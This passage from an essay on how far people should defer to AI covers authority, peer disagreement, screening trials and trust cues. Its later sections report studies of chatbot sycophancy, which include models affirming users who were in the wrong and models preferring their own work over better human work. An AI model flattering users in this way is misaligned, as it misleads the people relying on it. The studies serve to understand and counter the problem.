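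Critics of Zagzebski have emphasized cases of agreement. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption gives problematic results when a person and an authority already share a belief, perhaps even for the same reasons. Katherine Dormandy makes the point in terms of probability, in an argument Jäger describes. If I have a good reason for a belief and then learn that an authority holds it too, my reason and the authority's opinion together support the belief better than the authority's opinion alone, provided that neither reason makes the other less likely.

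Preemptionists answer that the authority has probably considered my reason already, so I would be counting it twice. Jäger doubts that anyone can make this objection precise, but a change to the example shows why it has some force. Suppose the AI errs only on questions the person also gets wrong. Both are then right in 70 per cent of cases, both are wrong in 10 per cent, and only the AI is right in the remaining 20. When they agree, the shared answer is right 87.5 per cent of the time, slightly below the AI's overall 90 per cent. When they disagree, the AI is always right. So agreement should raise confidence only if the errors are independent enough, and a single user can rarely tell whether they are.

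The philosopher Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption but not this argument for it, points out that the investor in Raz's example must either sell the shares or keep them, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. How useful suspending judgement is depends on how bad it is to be wrong. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses five, and no answer scores zero. A person who always copies the AI averages 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, a person who answers only when they agree with the AI averages 0.63 − 0.15 = 0.48.

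Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that a person will still do best by suspending it when the authority does. This is correct but incomplete, because only the user has both answers, and an AI that doesn't know the user's opinion can't take the disagreement into account.

### When the person should overrule the machine

A person's own view should also sometimes change the answer. If the AI's reliability is *a* and the person's is *p*, the probability that only the AI is right is *a*(1 − *p*), and the probability that only the person is right is *p*(1 − *a*). The first is larger whenever *a* is larger than *p*. When they disagree, the person should therefore side with whoever is more reliable on that particular case. Reliability on a single case can differ a great deal from average reliability.

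Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and an AI answers 90. On 10 of those questions, the person has information that the AI lacks and gets 9 right, while the AI gets 6. On the other 90, the person gets 61 right and the AI 84. If the person always follows the AI, they get 90 right answers. If they use their own judgement on the 10 questions and follow the AI on the rest, they get 93. To gain those three answers, they have to recognise which 10 questions they know more about. If they wrongly believe they have special knowledge on another 20, they will lose more than they gain.

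Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, discuss a case of this sort that Jäger retells. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layman looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann agree that the layman needn't preempt, but say this is because he now has a method at least as good as the astronomer's, which takes the question outside the astronomer's domain. Jäger replies that the astronomer would then also have lost authority if the layman had seen the comet and confirmed the prediction, which is absurd. It seems simpler to say that the astronomer is still the authority on comets, but looking is a better test of whether one is visible tonight.

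### Three objections, and how AI changes them

Lange argues that three standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine. The first is that preemption encourages uncritical deference. A layperson may have a good reason that a human authority has missed. Jäger tells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough and sent him a different way without explaining why. Bocheński obeyed, although the instructor may never have considered his reasons for choosing 9,500 feet.

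Lange thinks people are even more likely to assume that an AI has already taken everything into account, because its general record is so good. An opaque system also gives them little chance to notice when it hasn't. This is a reason to worry about users' attitudes, but it doesn't refute the track-record argument, since a system's record already includes the cases where it lacked a relevant fact. The concern counts against preemption only where the user can identify those cases.

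The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raises the second objection, entrenchment. Someone who grew up among terrorists or white supremacists will pick authorities from that community, and if they let those authorities' opinions replace their own reasons, they will have nothing left to correct those opinions with. Jäger answers that such leaders are not better placed to get the truth, so they are not authorities by his definition. He admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong leaders.

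Lange argues that the danger grows when algorithms also choose what people see. Lange also argues that AI systems lack the signs by which people recognise a failing human authority, such as hesitation or self-doubt. This second claim is too strong for chatbots, which can express doubt and give reasons. But these signs are less useful in a chatbot than in a person, because a chatbot can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

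The third objection is that if my reasons for a belief are good, giving them up as its basis seems to leave me worse off. Lange describes a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case the system weighed most heavily. If the doctor then stops considering the medical reasons, the belief rests only on an output that the doctor can't explain. The objection is strongest when people want to understand something as well as be right about it. Jäger observes that good teachers want pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where the others went wrong, not to replace them all with the teacher's opinion. This kind of understanding is more useful to a medical student than to a patient who needs to know within the hour whether to go to hospital.

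### Lange's alternative

Lange proposes a total evidence view instead, in which an AI authority's verdict is one weighty reason that a person combines with their own. He turns this into a rule. The user should defer to the AI by default, but should withhold or reconsider deference in four conditions:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system.
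- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has reasons of their own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

In practice this is closer to preemption than the names suggest. When none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, and the rule omits the changes in confidence that the calculation requires. Some preemptionists already allow for most of the exceptions. Grundmann, for instance, lets laypeople reject a supposed authority if other authorities disagree, if its reasoning contains logical mistakes, or if its claims have false implications in other fields. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower thesis, on which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited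 range of cases. The main difference is the fourth condition, which lets users bring in their own reasons about the question itself.

Laypeople will find some of these conditions much easier to apply than others. A program that reads mammograms has a stated purpose, so a patient can tell that a question about back pain falls outside its domain. A general chatbot has no such stated limits, so its user would have to find out whether anyone had tested it on questions like theirs. The second condition is even harder to apply, because users see only a few answers and often never learn which were right.

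Disagreement between authorities is the easiest condition to check, because the user can ask a doctor or a second AI. The user must then decide whether the second source is comparably reliable. Bell suggests using the clues people use to choose between human experts, such as track records, signs of bias and what other authorities think. If two sources are each right 90 per cent of the time, err independently and disagree, their opinions cancel out. A person who is right 70 per cent of the time must then rely on their own view and still has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Since this is well below the 90 per cent that either source alone seemed to offer, the person has good reason to look for a third source.

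The fourth condition is the most open to abuse, because almost anyone who wants to keep an opinion can find something the AI might have missed. Laypeople do have facts that an AI lacks, such as what they ate or which drugs they took, but they often can't tell whether those facts matter. Orenstein thought his pain came from grinding his teeth. If he had treated this as a reason that ChatGPT had overlooked, he would have stayed at home, even though ChatGPT had suggested a jaw problem earlier.

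Lange sensibly suggests getting round this by giving the AI the new information and asking for a fresh assessment. This works less well if the user also reveals which answer they want, because language models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

The rule therefore suits professionals better than the public. A radiologist, for instance, can judge whether a scan is unusual. Lange also hopes that looking out for such exceptions will keep experts' skills from fading. For laypeople, researchers and regulators have to do much of the checking before the conversation starts, by testing the system and publishing the results.

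### Where AI has earned authority

By Lange's standard, few current AI systems are authorities. To qualify, a system must show sustained accuracy in its domain, and users must be able to check that it remains reliable and notice when one of the four conditions holds. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical testing come close.

The best evidence of this kind comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the standard practice. In the other, an AI program sorted the mammograms by risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk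 mammograms, two read the high-risk ones, and the program also supported their decisions.

The radiologists who worked with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44 per cent lower, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

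Radiologists stayed involved throughout, so the trial shows that AI can improve their judgement but doesn't show that AI should replace it. The programme did defer to the AI on one question, which was whether a scan needed a second radiologist. Since the AI group did better overall, that deference seems to have been wise, or at least to have done less harm than the AI's other help did good.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing AI's verdicts on their own. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone led to the detection of 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.04. By Jäger's definition, an AI that only matches radiologists is not an authority for them, because the gap between them is too small. It could still be an authority for a patient, who can't read a mammogram.

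AI has gone further in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result with computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

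An AI that helps settle the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, is clearly well placed to find the truth about some mathematics. But nobody had to defer to it. Mathematicians could rely on Lean to check the steps, and could read the statement Lean had checked to confirm that it was the hypothesis. If Claude had only said that the hypothesis was true, they would have learned very little, since most of them already believed it. When people can check an answer this thoroughly, they don't need to decide whether the AI is an authority. That question remains for most medical and legal advice, which they can't check in this way.

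Success in mathematics is also weak evidence of ability at ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking an AI to choose between its answer and a person's may be a poor way to settle a disagreement between them.

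A model that falls short of a professional standard could still be an authority for people who know less. Its research plan might disappoint an Epoch researcher but still be much better than one written by somebody who has never planned a study. But the results give Epoch's own staff no reason to replace their own judgement with the models' on these tasks.

General rankings are a poor guide to such differences. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but Hong found Fable 17 percentage points ahead on the real tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that an earlier version of Astra had a record score in mathematics but trailed an earlier version of Fable in software engineering. Someone choosing which of the two to believe would need to consider the subject of the question.

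Authority therefore has to be established for each domain and for particular users. Even within medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, distinguishes tasks such as spotting abnormalities in images from open-ended diagnosis, and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. A woman could reasonably give great weight to a well-tested program's reading of her mammogram and much less to a chatbot's opinion on treatment, unless somebody had tested the chatbot on questions like hers.

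## The view that AI can be a peer

An authority must be much better placed to judge a question than the person who consults it, and on many questions a chatbot isn't. A professional editor may find that a chatbot catches about as many mistakes in a manuscript as she does. Philosophers call a source like this an epistemic peer, and *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) offers a test for one. An adviser is your peer on a question if, before thinking it through, you consider the two of you equally likely to be mistaken should you end up disagreeing. The same friend may be your peer on arithmetic but not, in Elga's example, on euthanasia.

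### What to do when a peer disagrees

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in his head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should treat the two figures as about equally likely.

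Elga defends this response, the equal weight view, by arguing that rejecting it has an absurd consequence. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you are entitled to be 70 per cent confident in your own verdict whenever you disagree. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70, and you would conclude that you were the better judge without having learned who won any of the races. Elga infers that you should have been only 50 per cent confident each time.

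Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose they study the same evidence for a claim, and it supports 20 per cent confidence. One becomes 20 per cent confident and the other 80 per cent. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50 per cent, although only one of them made a mistake. The view also does badly when both are wrong. If the evidence supports 30 per cent but they arrive at 70 and 90, the view implies that it is reasonable for both to settle on 80.

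On Kelly's own view, what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. (He calls this the total evidence view, a name Lange uses for a view about authorities.) Kelly had taken a stronger position in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), arguing that a peer's disagreement does not by itself tend to undermine a carefully considered opinion. In the later paper, he accepts that a mathematician who has found a correct proof should still lose some confidence if one colleague after another examines and rejects it.

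Both sides therefore now accept that a peer's disagreement should usually change people's opinions somewhat, but they still dispute how much. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) defends the view that peers who disagree should move their opinions towards each other, and reports that critics have gone as far as writing an obituary for that view.

### A person and a chatbot with equal records

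Suppose a tax adviser and a chatbot have each answered the same 200 yes-or-no questions about whether an expense is deductible, and each got 170 right. Because their totals are equal, each was right equally often when they disagreed, so they are peers on such questions by Elga's test. In a new case, the adviser is 80 per cent confident that an expense is deductible, while the chatbot puts the chance at 20 per cent.

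On the equal weight view, she should drop to 50 per cent. On Kelly's view, her new figure depends on what the rules and receipts support. It should be between 50 and 80 per cent if she read them correctly, and below 50 if she misread them. But she may feel equally sure either way. Kelly accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel the same but denies that they justify a belief equally well. He may be right about justification, but his view gives her no new figure until she rechecks the rules.

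On both views, she should become less confident and look again. The views also coincide in cases where no other evidence is left. In Kelly's example, two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, and neither owner should prefer their own. The adviser would be in much the same position if she had lost the paperwork and remembered only her verdict.

Christensen argues against responding to a disagreement by saying "I have my opinion and you have yours." In one example, two doctors disagree about a theory that calls for an excruciating treatment. One thinks the theory is 65 per cent likely to be true, and the other thinks it is 35 per cent likely. The first can't reasonably order the treatment while granting that the evidence supports his colleague's figure just as well. The adviser has less at stake when she disagrees with the chatbot, but she also has to decide what to put on the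 tax return.

Elga's horse-race argument applies to people who use chatbots every day. Someone who sides with themselves in every disagreement will soon conclude that the chatbot is unreliable, even though they have only observed that it disagrees with them.

### Treating a chatbot like a testifier

These arguments were about people, who have beliefs and can mean what they say. A chatbot may have no beliefs, but Kelly gives a reason to think this doesn't matter here. He argues that another person's belief is evidence in the same way that litmus paper turning red is evidence of acid, because each is a reliable sign of how things are. A chatbot's answer can be a reliable sign too.

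Bell turns this kind of reasoning into a method, which he calls Modeling as a Testifier. To decide whether and how to rely on an AI, people reason as if it were a human testifier, then apply the conclusion to the AI where the likeness holds. He adapts three conditions from the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science:

1. The person and the AI share observable features, such as a track record.
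2. In the person's case, those features cause or justify the thing in question, such as deserving to be believed.
3. No known difference between them would break that connection in the AI's case.

In the tax example, a colleague who got 170 of 200 questions right would deserve equal weight because of that record. A chatbot with the same record seems to deserve the same weight, whether or not its answers literally count as testimony. It can't be sincere, but sincerity doesn't affect how many questions it got right.

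If the first comparison fits poorly, people can adjust the person they imagine. For an AI that talks to patients in a flat tone, Bell suggests imagining a nurse without the usual emotional responses. He also responds to the objection that this is anthropomorphism, the mistake of ascribing human traits to a machine. His method applies to the AI only conclusions that don't depend on having a mind, so people can use it without attributing a mind to the AI.

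The method is less useful for questions about how a model's training affects its answers, because human testifiers have no equivalent of that training. Bell accepts this limit, but it matters for peerhood because training can make a model tend to agree with its users, and a model can have this tendency even if its track record equals a person's.

### A partner in thinking

A chatbot can also help a person think without having an equal record. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, want AI systems to be "thought partners" rather than only tools for thought. They argue that a good partner understands the user, is understandable to the user, and knows enough about the world for the two to work on common ground. They list things partners do together, including planning, learning, brainstorming, debating and reviewing each other's ideas.

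Suppose a shopkeeper plans to move her shop across town and asks a chatbot for the best reasons against it. It gives ten. She sees that six are worthless, but the other four include a penalty clause in her lease and the number of customers who come on foot, both of which she can check. These would be good objections whoever had raised them, so she benefits from a partner that was wrong more often than right. If she changes her plan, she has been persuaded by the reasons rather than deferring to the chatbot.

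This is a strong argument for using AI, because the person keeps reasoning and the AI has to meet a much lower standard than it would as an authority. But the person must be able to tell a good objection from a bad one. The shopkeeper can because she knows her trade, but a patient who asks for ten objections to a diagnosis may not know which to take seriously.

Partnership with AI may also help people who avoid arguing with one another. Willis (2026), in *Bridging the Divide*, proposes that people use language models to test reasons, rehearse arguments and explore opposing views without the social risk of a real quarrel. A reply, *Bridging Divides and Building Resilience*, calls the idea valuable but doubts that people will be easily persuaded to try it, or that private practice will carry over to public argument. People may still fear for their jobs or friendships in a real disagreement.

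Collins and colleagues judged that the systems of 2024 met only some of their standards, some of the time. Today's models are far more capable. But one of the standards is that a partner should understand the user's beliefs, including the false ones, and this carries a risk, because a system that can work out what someone believes is better able to flatter them as well as to correct them.

### Whether anyone can know that a chatbot is a peer

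The tax adviser had 200 checked answers, but hardly any chatbot user has that many. It can also be hard to tell whether another person is a peer. *Disagreement* (2012), also titled *A Good Peer Is Hard to Find*, discusses a sceptical argument that people must suspend judgement when an acknowledged peer disagrees. That argument applies only once someone has identified a peer. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge.

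AI's uneven ability is part of the challenge. Someone who is good at income tax is usually at least competent at inheritance tax, but a chatbot's record on one may be a poor guide to its ability on the other. General rankings hide such differences, as the results for Fable and Astra showed. The adviser and the chatbot also have different evidence. The adviser has met the client, while the chatbot has learned from more tax documents than the adviser could ever read.

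Elga can reply that his theory doesn't require exact equality. People need only estimate how likely the adviser is to be right if the two of them disagree, given the circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think clearly in hot weather, you can be 80 per cent confident that your friend is the one who is wrong if you disagree on a hot day. Similarly, a tax adviser who knows that her chatbot tends to miss recent changes in the law can favour her own judgement when a case depends on one.

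The answer itself can be a reason to think a peer is wrong. In a variant of the restaurant case, one friend calculates a share of $28 for a modest dinner and the other calculates $280. Elga says the first friend may keep believing $28, because an answer that looks absurd is more likely to be wrong. This reasoning can help people reject a chatbot's absurd answers, but it doesn't help them detect plausible mistakes.

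The gap in evidence is partly fixable too. Elga says that if a weather forecaster doesn't know you have been seeding the clouds, you should believe what she would believe if she knew. The adviser can often give a chatbot the missing documents, as Lange suggests, and see what it concludes. The adviser can't absorb everything the model learned in training, but she can ask for its sources.

These replies show that people can reason sensibly about an adviser that isn't their equal. But they don't include an estimate of its reliability, and a user without that estimate can only guess whether a chatbot is a peer.

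### What a peer's agreement is worth

Most of the philosophical debate is about disagreement, but agreement can mislead people more easily because it gives them no reason to recheck their judgement. An adviser's agreement counts as evidence only if the adviser could have disagreed.

In the earlier example, the adviser is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the user on 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. The adviser therefore agrees with 90 per cent of the user's right answers but only 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by nine, from 7:3 to 63:3, which raises the user's confidence from 70 to about 95 per cent.

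Now suppose the adviser echoes the user half the time, whether or not the user is right, and otherwise answers as before. A user who is right gets agreement 95 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), and a user who is wrong gets it 55 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). The ratio of the two rates falls from 9 to about 1.7 (0.95/0.55).

| How often the adviser echoes | Chance of agreement if the user is right | Chance of agreement if the user is wrong | Ratio | Confidence after agreement, starting from 70% |
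|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 95% |
| 10% of the time | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 | 92% |
| Half the time | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 80% |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

Even occasional echoing makes agreement much less informative. If an adviser echoes users one time in ten, the ratio for its agreement falls by almost half. Its disagreement, however, remains just as informative. The adviser who echoes half the time disagrees with 5 per cent of users who are right and 45 per cent of users who are wrong, which is still a ratio of nine. People who suspect a chatbot of flattery should therefore discount its agreement but take its objections as seriously as before.

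Repetition makes the error worse. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who forms a hypothesis from one piece of evidence and asks an AI for more. If the AI picks examples that fit the hypothesis, and the user treats each as independent evidence, the user grows steadily more certain without getting closer to the truth. This can happen even if the user's only mistake is about where the examples come from.

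### How often chatbots affirm their users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions as well as their beliefs. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for general advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 posts.

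The models still affirmed the writer in 51 per cent of those posts. The Decoder describes a post from somebody who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. In the top reply, a person explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers report that AI affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did across all three sets. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero cannot be calculated.

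The Reddit figure also limits how much evidence such approval can provide. Assuming the forum's verdicts were correct, even models that affirmed every writer who was in the right would be only about twice as likely to affirm someone in the right as someone in the wrong (1/0.51), which is close to the ratio for the adviser who echoes half the time.

The team then ran three experiments on how affirmation affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or not. Participants rated themselves on seven-point scales, and the table shows how those who received sycophantic replies differed from the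 others.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the style nor the label significantly affected these two ratings. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted their source more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to the AI. They often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported very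 similar results for the first and third experiments.

The experiments compared affirmation with criticism and had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each. Nobody had established who was in the right in the live chats, and some participants may have had good reason to feel sure of themselves. All the participants lived in the United States. The models are also old, and newer ones may flatter less. But training still rewards flattery, because companies train models partly on users' ratings, and users rate flattery highly.

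### Getting an independent answer

The simplest remedy is to ask the chatbot before revealing an opinion. The tax adviser can write down her own answer, give the chatbot only the documents, and then compare the two answers. This is harder in a personal quarrel, because people describe a quarrel from their own side. The sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mentioned the other person less often, so it may help to ask the chatbot for that person's version of events.

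Users can also try to correct for flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) mathematically models two users with opposite leanings. Suppose two sisters value an inherited house at £220,000 and £200,000, and each gives an AI's estimate the same weight as her own. An honest estimate of £210,000 would halve the gap between them to £10,000. If the AI shifts its estimate by £6,000 in each sister's direction, they hear £216,000 and £204,000, and the gap shrinks only to £16,000. If it shifts by £12,000, the gap grows to £22,000. Sisters who knew the size of the shift could undo it and would again end up £10,000 apart.

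Real users don't know how large the shading is, and knowing that it might exist protects them only partly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user in a long conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. The user could become dangerously confident in a false belief, even after being warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Stopping the chatbot from making false claims didn't remove the danger either, presumably because selected true facts can also mislead.

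Checking surprising answers is sensible for each user but may encourage flattery overall. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, the economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best when the AI sometimes shifts its answers towards what users already believe. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best when the AI exaggerates in the other direction. No pattern of checking in their model makes truthful answers the company's best policy, so checking alone can't secure users an adviser that is free to disagree with them.

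## Whether people respond to a chatbot as they would to a person

Philosophers who write about authorities and peers ask how much people ought to believe a source, while psychologists study how people actually decide whom to believe. Most of what psychologists know about this comes from watching people deal with one another. The cues people rely on work well because of facts about human speakers, some of which don't hold for language models.

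### How people choose whom to believe

Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in 2010 that people can learn so much from one another only because they also exercise epistemic vigilance, which means guarding against lies and mistakes. People assess the speaker by asking themselves whether she knows the subject and means well, and they assess the content by noticing when a claim conflicts with something they already believe or a story is incoherent.

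A coherent story from a person is a fair sign of knowledge and honesty, because liars have to keep their inventions consistent and people who don't understand a subject soon contradict themselves. Coherence is weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, which can produce a coherent wrong answer as easily as a right one. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites research showing that vigilant people can detect bias, invented facts and incoherence in AI output, but that fluent replies often make them less vigilant.

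A chatbot's motives are also harder to judge than a person's. A customer is somewhat suspicious of a phone salesman because he earns more if she buys a more expensive phone. A chatbot appears to have no such interest, although the company behind it wants her to come back. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* describes a pattern it calls deferred trust, in which people who find other humans biased or unreliable turn to an AI because it seems more neutral or competent.

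Another cue is prestige, which Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White analysed in 2001. A young hunter may not know which of a great hunter's habits make him successful, but he can see whom others watch, praise and do favours for, and copy that person. Admirers give up time and favours, so they have a reason to choose someone who is really skilled. People give up little to use a free chatbot, and may use it only because it is quick, so its popularity is weaker evidence of its accuracy. People also extend prestige earned in one subject to others. Someone who reads about an AI's success in mathematics may expect it to be good at tenancy law as well, which is risky because AI's abilities are so uneven.

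People also take confidence as a sign of knowledge. In a 2004 study by Paul Price and Eric Stone, participants judged imaginary financial advisers who differed in how sure they were of their forecasts. Participants tended to prefer the more confident adviser and to think he knew more, even when he was overconfident. Confidence is still a useful cue among people, because they have some sense of what they know and lose credibility when they are confidently wrong. A chatbot has no such credibility to lose, so its confidence is informative only if the model can estimate how likely its answers are to be correct and its wording reflects that estimate.

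### What models know and what users think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Google's PaLM2. They measured each model's confidence by the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which users never see. Then they showed 301 people in the United States multiple-choice academic questions and trivia questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

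When one right and one wrong answer from a model were picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal confidence was therefore a rough guide to which answers were right, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

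On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual success rate would have guessed too high. But that can't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

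In a further experiment, the researchers made the models begin with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People's confidence in the answers closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were noticeably better at judging the answers.

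Judging the model better did not lead participants to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also answered the questions themselves, and 82 per cent of their answers matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. They could learn from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they usually didn't know enough to correct it.

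People interpret a chatbot's expressions of doubt much as they would a person's. They might do this out of social habit, or because they reasonably believe that the chatbot's hedges are informative.

### The social-habit account

The "computers are social actors" thesis, which Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon defended in a 2000 paper, holds that people respond socially to computers out of habit. They know that a computer is a machine, but when it gives social cues, they unthinkingly apply the social rules they use with people. *Talking body* lists early evidence that people thought better of a computer labelled as their teammate, preferred computers that flattered them and applied gender stereotypes to computers. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* reports that people also liked computers that praised other computers more than computers that praised themselves.

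Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves argued that because only living things behaved socially for most of human history, the brain never evolved a separate way of responding to machines that do. They concluded that everyone responds socially to such machines, whatever their experience with computers and even if they don't consciously anthropomorphise the machine.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated one of the founding experiments, from 1994. The experiment relies on people's tendency to judge an interviewer more kindly to their face than when somebody else asks. A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, tested them, told everyone they had got the same 8 of 12 questions right, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. In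 1994, with ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar's 132 participants gave an average rating of 5.7 on both.

Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them, as a computer that praised itself was in the early 1990s. But Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants in the next room were polite as well, because people now assume that computers share data. Both scores are close to the polite score from 1994, which fits this explanation. This is weak evidence, though, because American students in 1994 and students at a Dutch university in 2022 could differ for many other reasons.

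*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the thesis should still hold for chatbots because they are new and give much richer social cues than a desktop computer. This may be right, but it gives up the claim that experience makes no difference. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision of the thesis in which frequent users gradually replace the habits they learned from people with habits specific to machines. These new habits would depend on what users have learned about machines, which brings the thesis close to its main rival.

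### The belief account

In the rival account, from the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar, people judge a machine by their beliefs about machines, a mental shortcut Sundar calls the machine heuristic. People who think machines are precise and unbiased will trust one to add up a bill, while those who think machines can't understand feelings will doubt its advice on a quarrel. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, use the term "negative machine heuristic" for the unfavourable beliefs that machines are mechanistic, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions.

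A shortcut like this can be as quick and unreflective as a social habit, so the accounts don't disagree about how hard people think. They disagree about what people respond to. If habit is at work, a more humanlike machine should get more deference on any task. If beliefs are at work, deference should vary with the task, and a humanlike manner could even reduce it when people want a machine's precision. (Neither account covers people who defer mainly to save effort.)

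An experiment that Hedrih (2023) describes in *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* fits the belief account. Participants followed an AI more than a human on counting tasks, but followed a human more when interpreting images.

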